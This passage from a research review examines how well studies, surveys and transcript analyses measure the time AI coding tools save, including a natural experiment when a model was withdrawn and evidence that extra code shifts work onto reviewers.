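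Multiplying the speed-ups of successive models doesn't solve this either. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* notes that people stop doing some tasks by hand once a model can do them, so each generation of models is used for different work. AI companies also have good reason to train new models on the valuable and easily checked tasks that engineers do now. A test built from those tasks would exaggerate the gain on everything else.

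### A withdrawal that nobody could decline

Events outside researchers' control can take AI away from people who would not volunteer to work without it. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive forced Anthropic to withdraw it from all customers, and access returned on 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption as a natural experiment. Most of the affected developers' recorded work moved to Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model still available. Opus 4.8 had scored 10.8 percentage points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks.

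Claude Code can add a line to a pull request that names the model used. From these lines, Hua identified 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days, and 8,908 others who had used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. The outcome was the merge rate, here the share of pull requests that became part of the project's code within seven days. Hua compared how this rate changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences:

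effect = (Fable users' rate with access − their rate without it) − (change in the other group's rate between the same periods).

If Fable users' rate were 94% with access and 91% without it, while the other group's rate fell from 93% to 91% over the same days, the estimated effect of access would be 3 − 2 = 1 percentage point. Subtracting the other group's change removes influences that affect everyone, such as holidays. Hua's full model also accounts for lasting differences between developers and averages the periods before and after the withdrawal.

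Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. As a check, Hua also compared the withdrawal period with the two weeks before Fable 5's release. Nobody had the model in either period, so the true difference should be about zero. The estimate was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with zero but larger in magnitude than the main result. The study therefore can't reliably detect an effect of one or two points.

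Developers didn't always use Fable 5 when they had access to it. They used it in 82% of their labelled pull requests in the first three days, but in only 27% during the two weeks after its return. Allowing for this, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0) for each pull request that used the model.

Hua also followed 1,208 developers who switched to a newer Claude model at one of five other releases in 2026. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Across six releases, people who switched had 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than people who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%). These developers chose when to switch, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the forced withdrawal, but it covers more people.

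The withdrawal prevented developers from opting out, but it didn't remove every selection effect. Only about 1% of merged pull requests made with Claude Code name the model in their description. Among the Fable users, the share of all pull requests that credited Claude fell from 16.5% in the first three days to 6.7% during the withdrawal. If they gave different tasks to other tools in that period, the labelled pull requests before and after aren't fully comparable. Hua repeated the analysis with all of these developers' pull requests and found a change of 0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3), but Fable 5 appears in so few of them that this analysis could easily miss an effect.

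A ban on an AI tool can show how people perform without it, even when volunteers refuse to work without AI. Hua cites a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, which found no change in the overall output of experienced developers. The ban was in 2023 and applied to a chatbot, so the finding is of little use for predicting the effect of losing a current coding agent.

### Why the two results need not conflict

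METR's pilot found a 1.8-fold speed-up with Fable 5, while Hua found almost no change in merging. The two studies compared Fable 5 with different older models. METR's was Opus 4.6, which scored 53.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, about 27 points below Fable 5's 80.0%. Most of Hua's developers fell back on Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2%, about 11 points below Fable 5.

The merge rate also had little room to rise. In the week before an upgrade, developers who were about to switch already had 94.5% of their pull requests merged within seven days, and 84% of these developers had all of theirs merged. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the withdrawal study, 95% had been merged by the developer who wrote them, and 90% had no approval from any other account. A merge in these data therefore mostly means that the developer was satisfied with the work, not that a reviewer approved it. Hua acknowledges that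 the estimates are too small if better models help mainly when somebody else reviews the code. Outcomes with more room to improve didn't clearly change either. About 75% of pull requests were merged within one hour both with and without Fable 5 (a difference of 0.0 points, −5.8 to +5.8).

Most importantly, Hua didn't measure human time. If the programmer with the invoice error needs 20 minutes with Fable 5 and 36 with an older model, and merges the correction either way, the merge rate is the same even though the programmer works 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5. The paper's title claims more than such data can support, because the same number of merged changes may have taken fewer hours.

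The weekly counts are strong evidence against a typical new model leading, within a week, to a large increase in the number of changes its users complete. If developers became 1.8 times as fast and used all the time they gained for more pull requests of the same kind, the number merged would rise by 80%. The upper end of Hua's interval for the six releases is about 10%. However, most of those releases were smaller steps than the one METR tested, and developers can also spend saved time on larger changes or other work, or not work during it.

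## How reliable are estimates of time saved when nobody timed the alternative?

Most published figures for the time AI saves rely on a comparison that nobody timed. Someone finishes a task with AI, and then that person or a language model estimates how long it would have taken without AI. METR's early 2025 trial allows a rare check on such estimates because Becker and colleagues recorded both how long developers worked and how much time they believed AI saved.

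Before the trial, the 16 developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had reduced their time by 20%, but the measured time was 19% longer with AI. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it, later believed they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists forecasting an average reduction of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts forecasting 38%, although they had detailed information about the trial and could earn $50 or more for an accurate answer.

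The developers could tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. Screen recordings also confirmed their reports of how long they had worked. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without, so nobody saw both times for the same task.

### Why do people overestimate the saving?

Expectation is the best-supported cause of the error. The experts had done none of the work, yet they overestimated the saving more than the developers did, so the error can arise without any experience of the tasks. After about 30 hours of work each, the developers changed their own estimate by only four percentage points.

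Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found a similar error in experiments with 2,691 people on simple tasks, such as naming five Olympic medalists. In one experiment, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take. Others were randomly assigned to do the tasks alone or with a chatbot.

| Average seconds per task | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 | 93.7 |
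| With AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Saving | 55.7 | 7.5 |

People predicted their unaided times well, but tasks with AI took twice as long as they expected. The measured time saving from AI was small and could be due to chance, and on the easier tasks AI made people 10 seconds slower. Writing the prompt alone took 48.7 seconds, more than people had predicted for the whole task, and dealing with the answer took another 37.6 seconds. Their predictions may have included only the chatbot's work.

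A little practice didn't correct the error. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had people do two tasks either with AI or alone. Those who had used AI then chose it for 44.5% of further easy tasks, while those who had worked alone chose it for 27.7%. The AI group was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. The sessions were short, so people might still learn more from months of use.

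Lower perceived effort is a plausible second cause. Participants rated the effort at 2.36 on a seven-point scale without AI and 1.74 with it, although the time hardly changed. Someone who judges time by effort would therefore conclude that AI is faster. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), by the same group, reports a correlation of only 0.26 between time and perceived effort. A direct test of this explanation would require changing the effort while keeping the time constant, which neither paper does. The developers in METR's study disagreed about whether AI made their work easier.

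Unnoticed waiting explains little of the gap between remembered and measured time in METR's trial. Developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for AI output, so even if they had noticed none of it, they would still have remembered taking 1.19 × 0.96 ≈ 1.14 times as long as without AI. Waits were also short in the chatbot experiment, where a response took about three seconds. Waiting could matter more with agents that run for half an hour.

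Nobody has tested the role of memory directly. Yu and colleagues' participants were too optimistic before they had anything to remember, so the error doesn't require poor memory. Poor memory could still add to the error when people look back over several weeks, as METR's developers did.

### Do self-reports and logs ever agree?

METR knows of only one study, its own early-2025 trial, that collected both survey answers and experimental measurements of the same quantity from the same people. Other comparisons are looser. For example, *Evolving with AI* (2026) compares survey answers with records from developers' code editors. In the survey, 82.3% of respondents said that AI tools had increased their productivity. In the records, the number of characters typed rose faster among AI users than among non-users. Both results point upwards, but characters typed measure activity, so the agreement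 doesn't confirm that anyone saved time.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, concludes that perceived effects are more positive than objectively measured ones. Part of this gap may be due to when the studies were done. METR points out that most relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most surveys in 2025 or later, when the tools were much better.

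People can also like a tool without reporting that it saves them much time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports survey answers from 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot. While 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied but reported saving only 30 minutes a week, and more than 100 reported saving over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. Satisfaction is therefore a poor proxy for reported time savings, whether or not those reports are accurate.

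### What did technical workers say in 2026?

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The survey distinguished speed gain, or how much faster people do their tasks, from value gain, or how much more useful work they produce. The median speed gain was threefold, while the median value gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

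METR asked respondents about value in three ways: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of last month's value they would have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months would have produced about half the value in one, so answers to the first and third questions should agree, but they differed noticeably. The wording of a survey question can thus change the result even when the people and their work stay the same.

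Respondents to METR's survey put their value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what the developers in METR's trial believed at about that time, since a 20% saving in time is a speed gain of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Those developers were in fact slower with AI. The survey's respondents were different people doing different work, so this doesn't prove them wrong, but a plausible estimate that agrees with other self-reports may share their error. Subtracting the trial's gap between believed and measured speed wouldn't correct the 2026 answers, because that gap came from 16 people using older tools.

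METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that knowing about the earlier gap between belief and measurement made their answers more accurate. Other possible explanations are that they overcorrected or that AI helps less with their work. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold value gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

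The sample limits how far the medians generalize to technical workers. METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, but the rate among its staff and their contacts was much higher. People with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer a long survey. About 70% of respondents were paid, with payments averaging $200. Many respondents complained of fatigue.

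As a check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary, which suggests they value the tools highly. But METR calls this evidence weak. A language model estimated the salaries, the sacrifice was hypothetical, and an employer captures much of the benefit of faster work.

Surveys inside AI companies have similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about value instead of asking individual workers about speed.

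### How can a threefold speed gain be worth so little?

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. With AI, the researcher spends 36 hours on ordinary work at the old speed and four on an interactive dashboard that would have taken 84 hours by hand. Without AI, the same tasks would take 36 + 84 = 120 hours, so the speed gain is 120 / 40 = 3. If the dashboard is as useful as six hours of ordinary work, the week produces 42 hours' worth of value instead of 40, a value gain of 5%.

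Task substitution is a shift towards tasks that AI makes quick, including some that weren't worth doing before. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call the extreme cases "Cadillac tasks". One author started building personal apps when an AI model could produce a working one from a single request. Each app would once have taken months, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him.

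In a companion note, METR (2026) shows that the value gain should lie between two speed gains, one calculated for the tasks people did before AI and the other for the tasks they do now. In its example, an engineer writes documents and pull requests, and the value of the work is √(documents × pull requests), so both are needed. AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one and leaves documents unchanged. With ten hours to spend, the engineer's best choices are these:

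| | Hours per document | Hours per pull request | Documents | Pull requests | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2.24 |
| With AI | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |

- Speed gain on old tasks: five documents and one pull request took 10 hours and now take 6, so the gain is 10 / 6 ≈ 1.67.
- Speed gain on new tasks: five documents and five pull requests take 10 hours and would have taken 30, so the gain is 30 / 10 = 3.
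- Value gain: 5.00 / 2.24 ≈ 2.24.

With AI, the engineer could have produced 1.67 times the old mix in ten hours but preferred the new mix, so the new mix must be worth at least 1.67 times as much as the old. Without AI, the engineer could have produced a third of the new mix in ten hours but preferred the old mix, so the new mix is worth at most three times as much as the old. Economists use the same reasoning to find upper and lower bounds on changes in the cost of living.

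The argument assumes that doubling all the work doubles its value, and that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time accordingly. The experiments described above cast doubt on whether people know this. Someone who wrongly believes that AI saves time may shift time to tasks that it slows down, and METR accepts that the order of the three gains could then reverse.

If people answer a survey question about productivity by imagining doing this month's tasks without AI, they report the gain on new tasks, which is usually the largest of the three gains. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys do this. In March 2026, Anthropic's employees reported a median fourfold gain in output.

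### Estimating the alternative from transcripts

A log can replace people's memory of how long they worked, but it contains no record of the work they would have done without AI. METR's transcript study, by Amy Deng, fills this gap with a language model's estimate. It covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, Deng calculated

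time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI.

Deng calculated the time with AI by adding up the ten-minute windows in which the person typed a message, and used two models to estimate the time without AI. GPT-4o shortened the transcripts by summarising what the agent did, while keeping the changes to the code. GPT-5 then read each shortened transcript, identified which requests had succeeded, and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same results.

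GPT-5 was instructed to count only the net result. Work that the user rejected or abandoned counted as zero minutes, and so did setting up agents, which nobody would do without AI. If the agent introduced a trivial bug and then fixed it, the repair added no time. These rules prevent an agent's detours from being counted as human time saved. They also require the model to judge whether the work succeeded, and it tended to assume success when a user left a session without complaint.

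Deng compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated eight more from the resulting pull requests and issues. On average, the model's figures were within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and the correlation between their logarithms was 0.83. Nobody had timed the tasks being done by hand, so this only compares one set of estimates with another. The correlation also can't reveal a constant proportional error. If the model doubled every human estimate, the correlation would be perfect, but the time savings factor would be twice as large. The model's estimates were longer than the human ones in most cases.

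The time savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 once Deng allowed for day-to-day variation. The best single estimate for each person was:

| Staff member | Average main agents at once | Hours a day with Claude Code | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
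| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

People who ran more agents in parallel generally had higher factors. Staff member A often had over ten terminal sessions open, and wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, which sometimes let agents run alone for one to three hours or more. Working in parallel may well have saved A time, and this gain might not have shown up in METR's early-2025 trial, which assigned issues one at a time. But a sample of seven people is too small to establish the cause, and the extra tasks that A ran in parallel may have been less valuable.

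Multiplying A's hours by A's factor gives roughly 130 hours of unaided work per active day. No one could do that much alone in a day, so without help A would have done much less of the work, or done it differently. The factor measures how long the output would take to reproduce unaided, so even a correct factor can be a poor measure of how much more A achieved.

The ratio for a single session can be very sensitive to the time counted with AI. A's highest factor was 196, for a session in which A typed two messages and an agent evaluated 23 software tools. The model estimated that the work would have taken 785 minutes without AI, so the method must have counted only about four minutes of A's time. If A had also spent 30 minutes reading the evaluation without typing, the factor would fall to 785 / 34 ≈ 23.

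### Why a soft upper bound?

Deng calls the factor a soft upper bound on the productivity gain for several reasons, including task substitution, where people use AI for work they wouldn't do without it. For the validation, a staff member estimated how long eight pull requests would have taken without AI. Three and a half of them, accounting for about 47% of the estimated time, were work this person wouldn't otherwise have done. In an internal survey at Anthropic, 27% of the work done with Claude was of this kind.

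GPT-5 probably also overestimated how long the work would have taken without AI. Its estimates assumed a generic experienced engineer, but the staff mostly did work they specialised in and would have finished sooner. It assessed each session separately, so it could count work that a later session undid, or count a failed attempt and the retry as two results.

The factor also covers only the tasks that people chose to do with Claude Code. Someone who spends four hours coding at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings does work that would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without Claude Code, so the gain for the whole day is 20 / 8 = 2.5. The bound is "soft" because the gain over all work could exceed it, for example if a person saved more time by writing with a chatbot. Deng thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

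Several staff members also estimated their own speed gain at the end of a few working days. Every self-estimate was below the transcript method's central figure for that person, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. By contrast, people in METR's trial believed in a time saving that the measurements contradicted. It is unclear whether the staff's self-estimates or the transcript method came closer to the truth, because both rely on guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI.

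### Anthropic's conversations and the Codex repository

Deng took the time savings factor from Anthropic's research on Claude conversations (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025), in which a language model estimated the time both with and without AI. METR's note on task substitution summarises the calculation. People regularly use Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and Claude reduces the time for those tasks by 80%, which makes them five times as fast. A standard economic approximation multiplies the share of work by the logarithm of the speed gain. The result, 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.18, is close to the published figure of about 17% more output.

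The tasks come from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, so they represent work from before AI. Using old tasks should make the estimate of value too low, but METR thinks this estimate is probably too high. Each O*NET task is a group of tasks. "Translate documents", for example, includes routine paragraphs that Claude speeds up fivefold and legal texts that it may hardly speed up. If people bring Claude mostly the routine paragraphs, the fivefold gain in those conversations overstates the gain for the whole group.

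Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applied a version of Deng's method to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three language models estimated how many hours an engineer without AI would need for each merged pull request, and Epoch used the median. It spread these hours over the days on which the contributor had saved changes, and totalled them by day for each of 41 core contributors. By these estimates, 8.2% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained work that would have taken an engineer without AI more than 24 hours, up from 2.0% a year earlier and 1.0% in the last quarter of 2025.

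The 24-hour mark is useful because it removes the need to measure active time. Nobody can do 30 hours of work in a day by hand, so if the estimate is right, the contributor must have had help. But although the three models ranked pull requests almost identically, the highest estimate for the typical pull request was 2.5 times the lowest. A day with 30 hours of work by one model's estimate could have 12 by another's. Dates can also mislead if someone works on a change for a week and saves it all on one day.

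| Estimate | Time with AI | Time without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's transcripts | Ten-minute windows with a typed message | Language model reads the session | 1.5 to 13 times, on tasks done with Claude Code |
| Anthropic's conversations | Language model's estimate | Language model's estimate | 80% less time per task, about 17% more output overall |
| Epoch AI's pull requests | Not measured | Median of three models that read the merged code | 8.2% of working days above 24 hours |

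Deng's comparison with human estimates doesn't apply to Epoch's figures, because Epoch's models read merged code instead of full transcripts. Epoch describes the result as only an upper bound on time saved. Its data are better evidence of change over time than of the amount saved, since a consistent overestimate would affect every quarter. But the trend could also be misleading if AI-written code has become longer or more elaborate than the code a person would write for the same purpose.

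### From eight times the code to a productivity gain

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In a July 2026 METR note, Kwa asks what gain the eightfold increase would imply, defining the gain as the factor by which all researchers would have to speed up all their work to achieve the same effect.

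Kwa's simplest model treats research output *Y* as a combination of code *C* and all other work *O*, such as thinking and running experiments:

*Y* = *C*^*β* · *O*^(1 − *β*),

where *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code grows by a factor *M* and other work stays the same, research output grows by *M*^*β*. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, the gain is √8 ≈ 2.83.

*β* is a guess, roughly the median of the values people told Kwa were reasonable. The estimated gain depends heavily on it, and would be 1.9 with *β* = 0.3 and 4.3 with *β* = 0.7.

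Kwa then varies how easily code can substitute for other work, using a number *σ* that is low when each is of little use without the other. This turns out to matter much less:

| *σ* | Speed gain per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If researchers can't do much with extra code alone, they move time to other work, so producing eight times the code would take a very large speed gain per hour. If code substitutes well for other work, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speed gain is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out when code output has risen about eightfold. A record of how Anthropic's researchers now divide their time would show which row is closest to reality.

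All these figures assume that a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate drops to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also write more lines for the same purpose. In METR's early-2025 trial, when developers were allowed to use AI, they added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines (range 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which implies a gain of about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers might also write code that is barely useful, or spend more time coding because it has become more fun.

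Kwa considers these effects too small to bring the gain below two and settles on about 2.5. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thinks a doubling is plausible but objects to inferring so much from one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's simplest formula would then give √2.5 ≈ 1.6. However, all of Kwa's models assume that AI speeds up only coding. If it made other work 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

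AI development also depends on computing power, so a gain in researchers' output need not speed it up by the same amount. Kwa cites a formula by Ryan Greenblatt under which a 2.83-fold gain for researchers speeds up development only 1.77-fold. METR later estimated the pace of development from the performance of Anthropic's models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the models were improving at about twice their previous rate on well-defined tasks (1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis), and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Because the assessment measures how fast models improve, it can't be used to work out how many hours any employee saved.

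Other measures of output are harder to inflate than lines of code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that salespeople closed more sales each and staff processed more contracts as AI agents spread. Output also rose among the same employees over time, so a change in who works there can't explain all of the increase. But employees chose when to adopt the tools, which weakens the comparison. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week.

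## How much work moves to reviewers and later maintainers?

Even an accurate estimate of the time a user saves can mislead, because other people also work on the result. Suppose the programmer needs 60 minutes to fix the invoice error by hand, and a colleague needs 15 minutes to review the fix. With an agent, the programmer needs 35 minutes, but the reviewer needs 30 because the code is unfamiliar even to the programmer. Months later, another developer needs 20 minutes to work out why the code rounds refunds the way it does.

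| Minutes | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 60 | 35 |
| Reviewer | 15 | 30 |
| Later developer | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 85 |

A study that timed only the programmer would report a saving of 42%, although total human effort rose by 13%.

Reviewers can also have more work even if each review takes no longer than before. If a team reviews 100 pull requests a week at 15 minutes each and agents raise the number to 123, its reviewers need almost six more hours a week. The effort per change is the same, so the extra hours are a loss only if the 23 additional changes aren't worth having.

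### What happened at firms that adopted agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) follows this kind of work across whole companies. The data come from Jellyfish, whose software helps firms track their engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms, roughly 700,000 workers and about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. The events include code changes, calendar entries and updates in Jira, a program for tracking tasks.

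Assistants that suggest code had little effect on how much code firms produced. After firms adopted them, lines of code rose by 12%, commits (saved sets of changes) by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were significant.

Finished work rose much less. Chen and Stratton counted resolved Jira issues, which teams close once the code is in use, and "epics", which are whole features or projects. Both increased slightly after firms adopted agents, but not significantly, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. These counts would miss a gain if issues had become larger, so the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change. They also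 found no significant change in employment, though their estimate for engineers is imprecise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code and finished work to code review. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the August version, gives their figures. Average review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%. Reviewers requested changes on about 25% of pull requests, up from 13%, while the size of pull requests did not change significantly.

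The researchers revised the paper in November with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| After adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Work events | About 300 million | 445 million |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | Not significant, gains above 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significant |
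| Review time | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The new estimate for resolved issues is higher than the limit in the August version, so agents may have increased finished work after all. In both versions, finished work rose far less than the amount of code.

The November version also estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and on review rose by 43.4%. If both figures refer to hours, the effect on the total depends on how people divided their time before. An engineer who used to code for 30 hours a week and review for six would now spend 23.2 + 8.6 = 31.8 hours on the two, or 12% less. The total would rise only if review had originally taken more than about 52% as long as coding (0.227 / 0.434). Agents may therefore have reduced total effort at many firms, even though reviews became slower.

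### What could break the comparison?

Like Hua, Chen and Stratton use difference-in-differences, but in a staggered form because firms adopt agents at different times. They can compare a firm that adopts agents in March with one that adopts them in September, until the second firm adopts them too.

The design assumes that, without adoption, early adopters would have followed the same trends as late adopters and firms that never adopted. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because buying such tools involves security checks, legal approval and small trials, which take longer at some firms than at others for reasons that have little to do with growth.

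The assumption would fail if firms tended to buy agents just as they started a large new product, because code and review would have increased anyway. It would also fail if adoption coincided with layoffs or a reorganisation. Similar trends before adoption would make the comparison more credible, but they can't rule out another change at the same time as adoption.

Stricter review rules can increase the number of requested changes even if the code is no worse than before, so the near doubling isn't a direct measure of code quality. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that, after AI-generated commits caused outages, the engineer's company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code. Such a rule adds real work, which should count as part of the effect of adopting agents.

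### Why longer reviews need not mean more reading

Review time usually means elapsed time. LinearB, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, separates the wait before a review starts, which it calls pickup time, from the time the review itself takes. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's study, the wait for a reviewer rose by 59.9% and the active review time by 58.5%. Even the second figure may include hours when the author was fixing the code or the reviewer was doing something else, because code platforms record when people comment or approve, not how long they read.

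A queue can lengthen the wait without adding a minute to any review. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten pull requests a day and six arrive, at random times. In a standard queueing model, the average time from arrival to completion is

1 / (capacity − arrivals) = 1 / (10 − 6) = 0.25 days.

If arrivals rise by 23% to 7.38 a day, the average delay becomes 1 / (10 − 7.38) ≈ 0.38 days. This delay is 53% longer than before, but the reviewer's working time rises by only 23%, entirely because there are more pull requests.

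Each pull request probably did need more attention, because a queue alone would not explain why reviewers wrote more comments and requested more changes. But attention probably increased less than time did. Multiplying the November increases in pull requests and active review time gives 1.357 × 1.585 ≈ 2.15, which would mean 115% more review work, whereas Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour rose 43.4%.

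### Much more code, somewhat more software

A second large study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), also found that gains shrink between writing code and delivering software. It covered more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026 and compared those who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the later period may have been using AI privately.

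Developers who had adopted code completion, interactive agents and autonomous agents produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as they would have without AI. They made 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases (versions packaged for users). MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) attributes the gap to human bottlenecks. Pipeline Mag cites an edition of the study covering more than 500,000 developers, in which autonomous agents raised commits by 240% and projects by 80%, but releases by only 30%.

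Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one is of little use without more of the other. If both have equal weight, an assumption made here for illustration, the output of one stage is

*Y* = (½ · *X*⁻³ + ½ · *H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

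where *X* is the output of the previous stage and *H* is human effort, both set to 1 before AI. If AI raises *X* to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, *Y* rises by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

Both studies find that finished work grows more slowly than code, but they cover different people and software. Chen and Stratton average over everyone at a firm that adopts agents, including people who hardly use them, while Demirer and colleagues follow individual adopters. This helps explain why pull requests rose by 23% in the first study and 150% in the second. Demirer and colleagues also use mostly public projects and leave out software that companies build for internal use, which Chen and Stratton's data can include.

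Chen and Stratton observed reviews directly, while Demirer and colleagues infer a human bottleneck from how the gains shrink. Task substitution could produce the same pattern, since personal apps that people never release would increase the amount of code without adding to reviewers' work. App store data offer some support for this explanation. The number of new apps rose, but their total use in the first three months did not, and a larger share failed to attract even a modest audience. Either poor quality or the time customers need to discover new apps could explain this.

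### How much work is it to review an agent's pull request?

Direct comparisons suggest that code written by agents needs somewhat more review, although none of the following studies timed the reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra time depends on whether a round is a one-line comment or an hour of testing.

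The same paper cites research showing that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that other AI tools do much of the reviewing for the rest. In Hua's sample, too, most pull requests had no approval from a second person. A comparison limited to reviewed code therefore omits many cases in which reviewers spent no time. Whether skipping review saved effort overall depends on how much work the uncaught errors cause later.

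Average review time can also obscure large differences between pull requests. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' pull requests tended either to merge at once or to go through repeated failed attempts. Suppose 70 of 100 pull requests take two minutes each to review and the other 30 take an hour each. The average is 19.4 minutes, but the 30 difficult ones take up 93% of the reviewers' time. If 20 of those 30 are never accepted, a study should still count the 20 hours spent reviewing them and divide those hours among the 80 accepted pull requests.

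Counting comments is a common way to estimate effort, but the count depends on the team as well as the code. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to predict comment counts and merge times from what is known when someone opens a pull request. Their models explained only a modest part of the variation, and the researchers suggest that reviewers' availability and the team's practices matter a great deal. A fair comparison would therefore have the same team review both kinds of code, ideally without knowing which is which.

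Some evidence suggests no extra burden. In a piece about a preliminary version of Chen and Stratton's study, Jellyfish reported that its customers' pull requests were moving through the pipeline faster and that code quality did not seem to suffer. It suggested that engineers might be spending the time they saved on testing or more thorough review, which would not appear as additional features. In Jellyfish's own engineering team, reviewers requested 39% fewer changes after the team began using an AI reviewer. Reviews still took longer from start to finish, which the company attributes to people having twice as many pull requests to handle. This is weak evidence because it comes from one team at a company that sells productivity software, but it illustrates how reviewers can become busier even when each change needs less correction.

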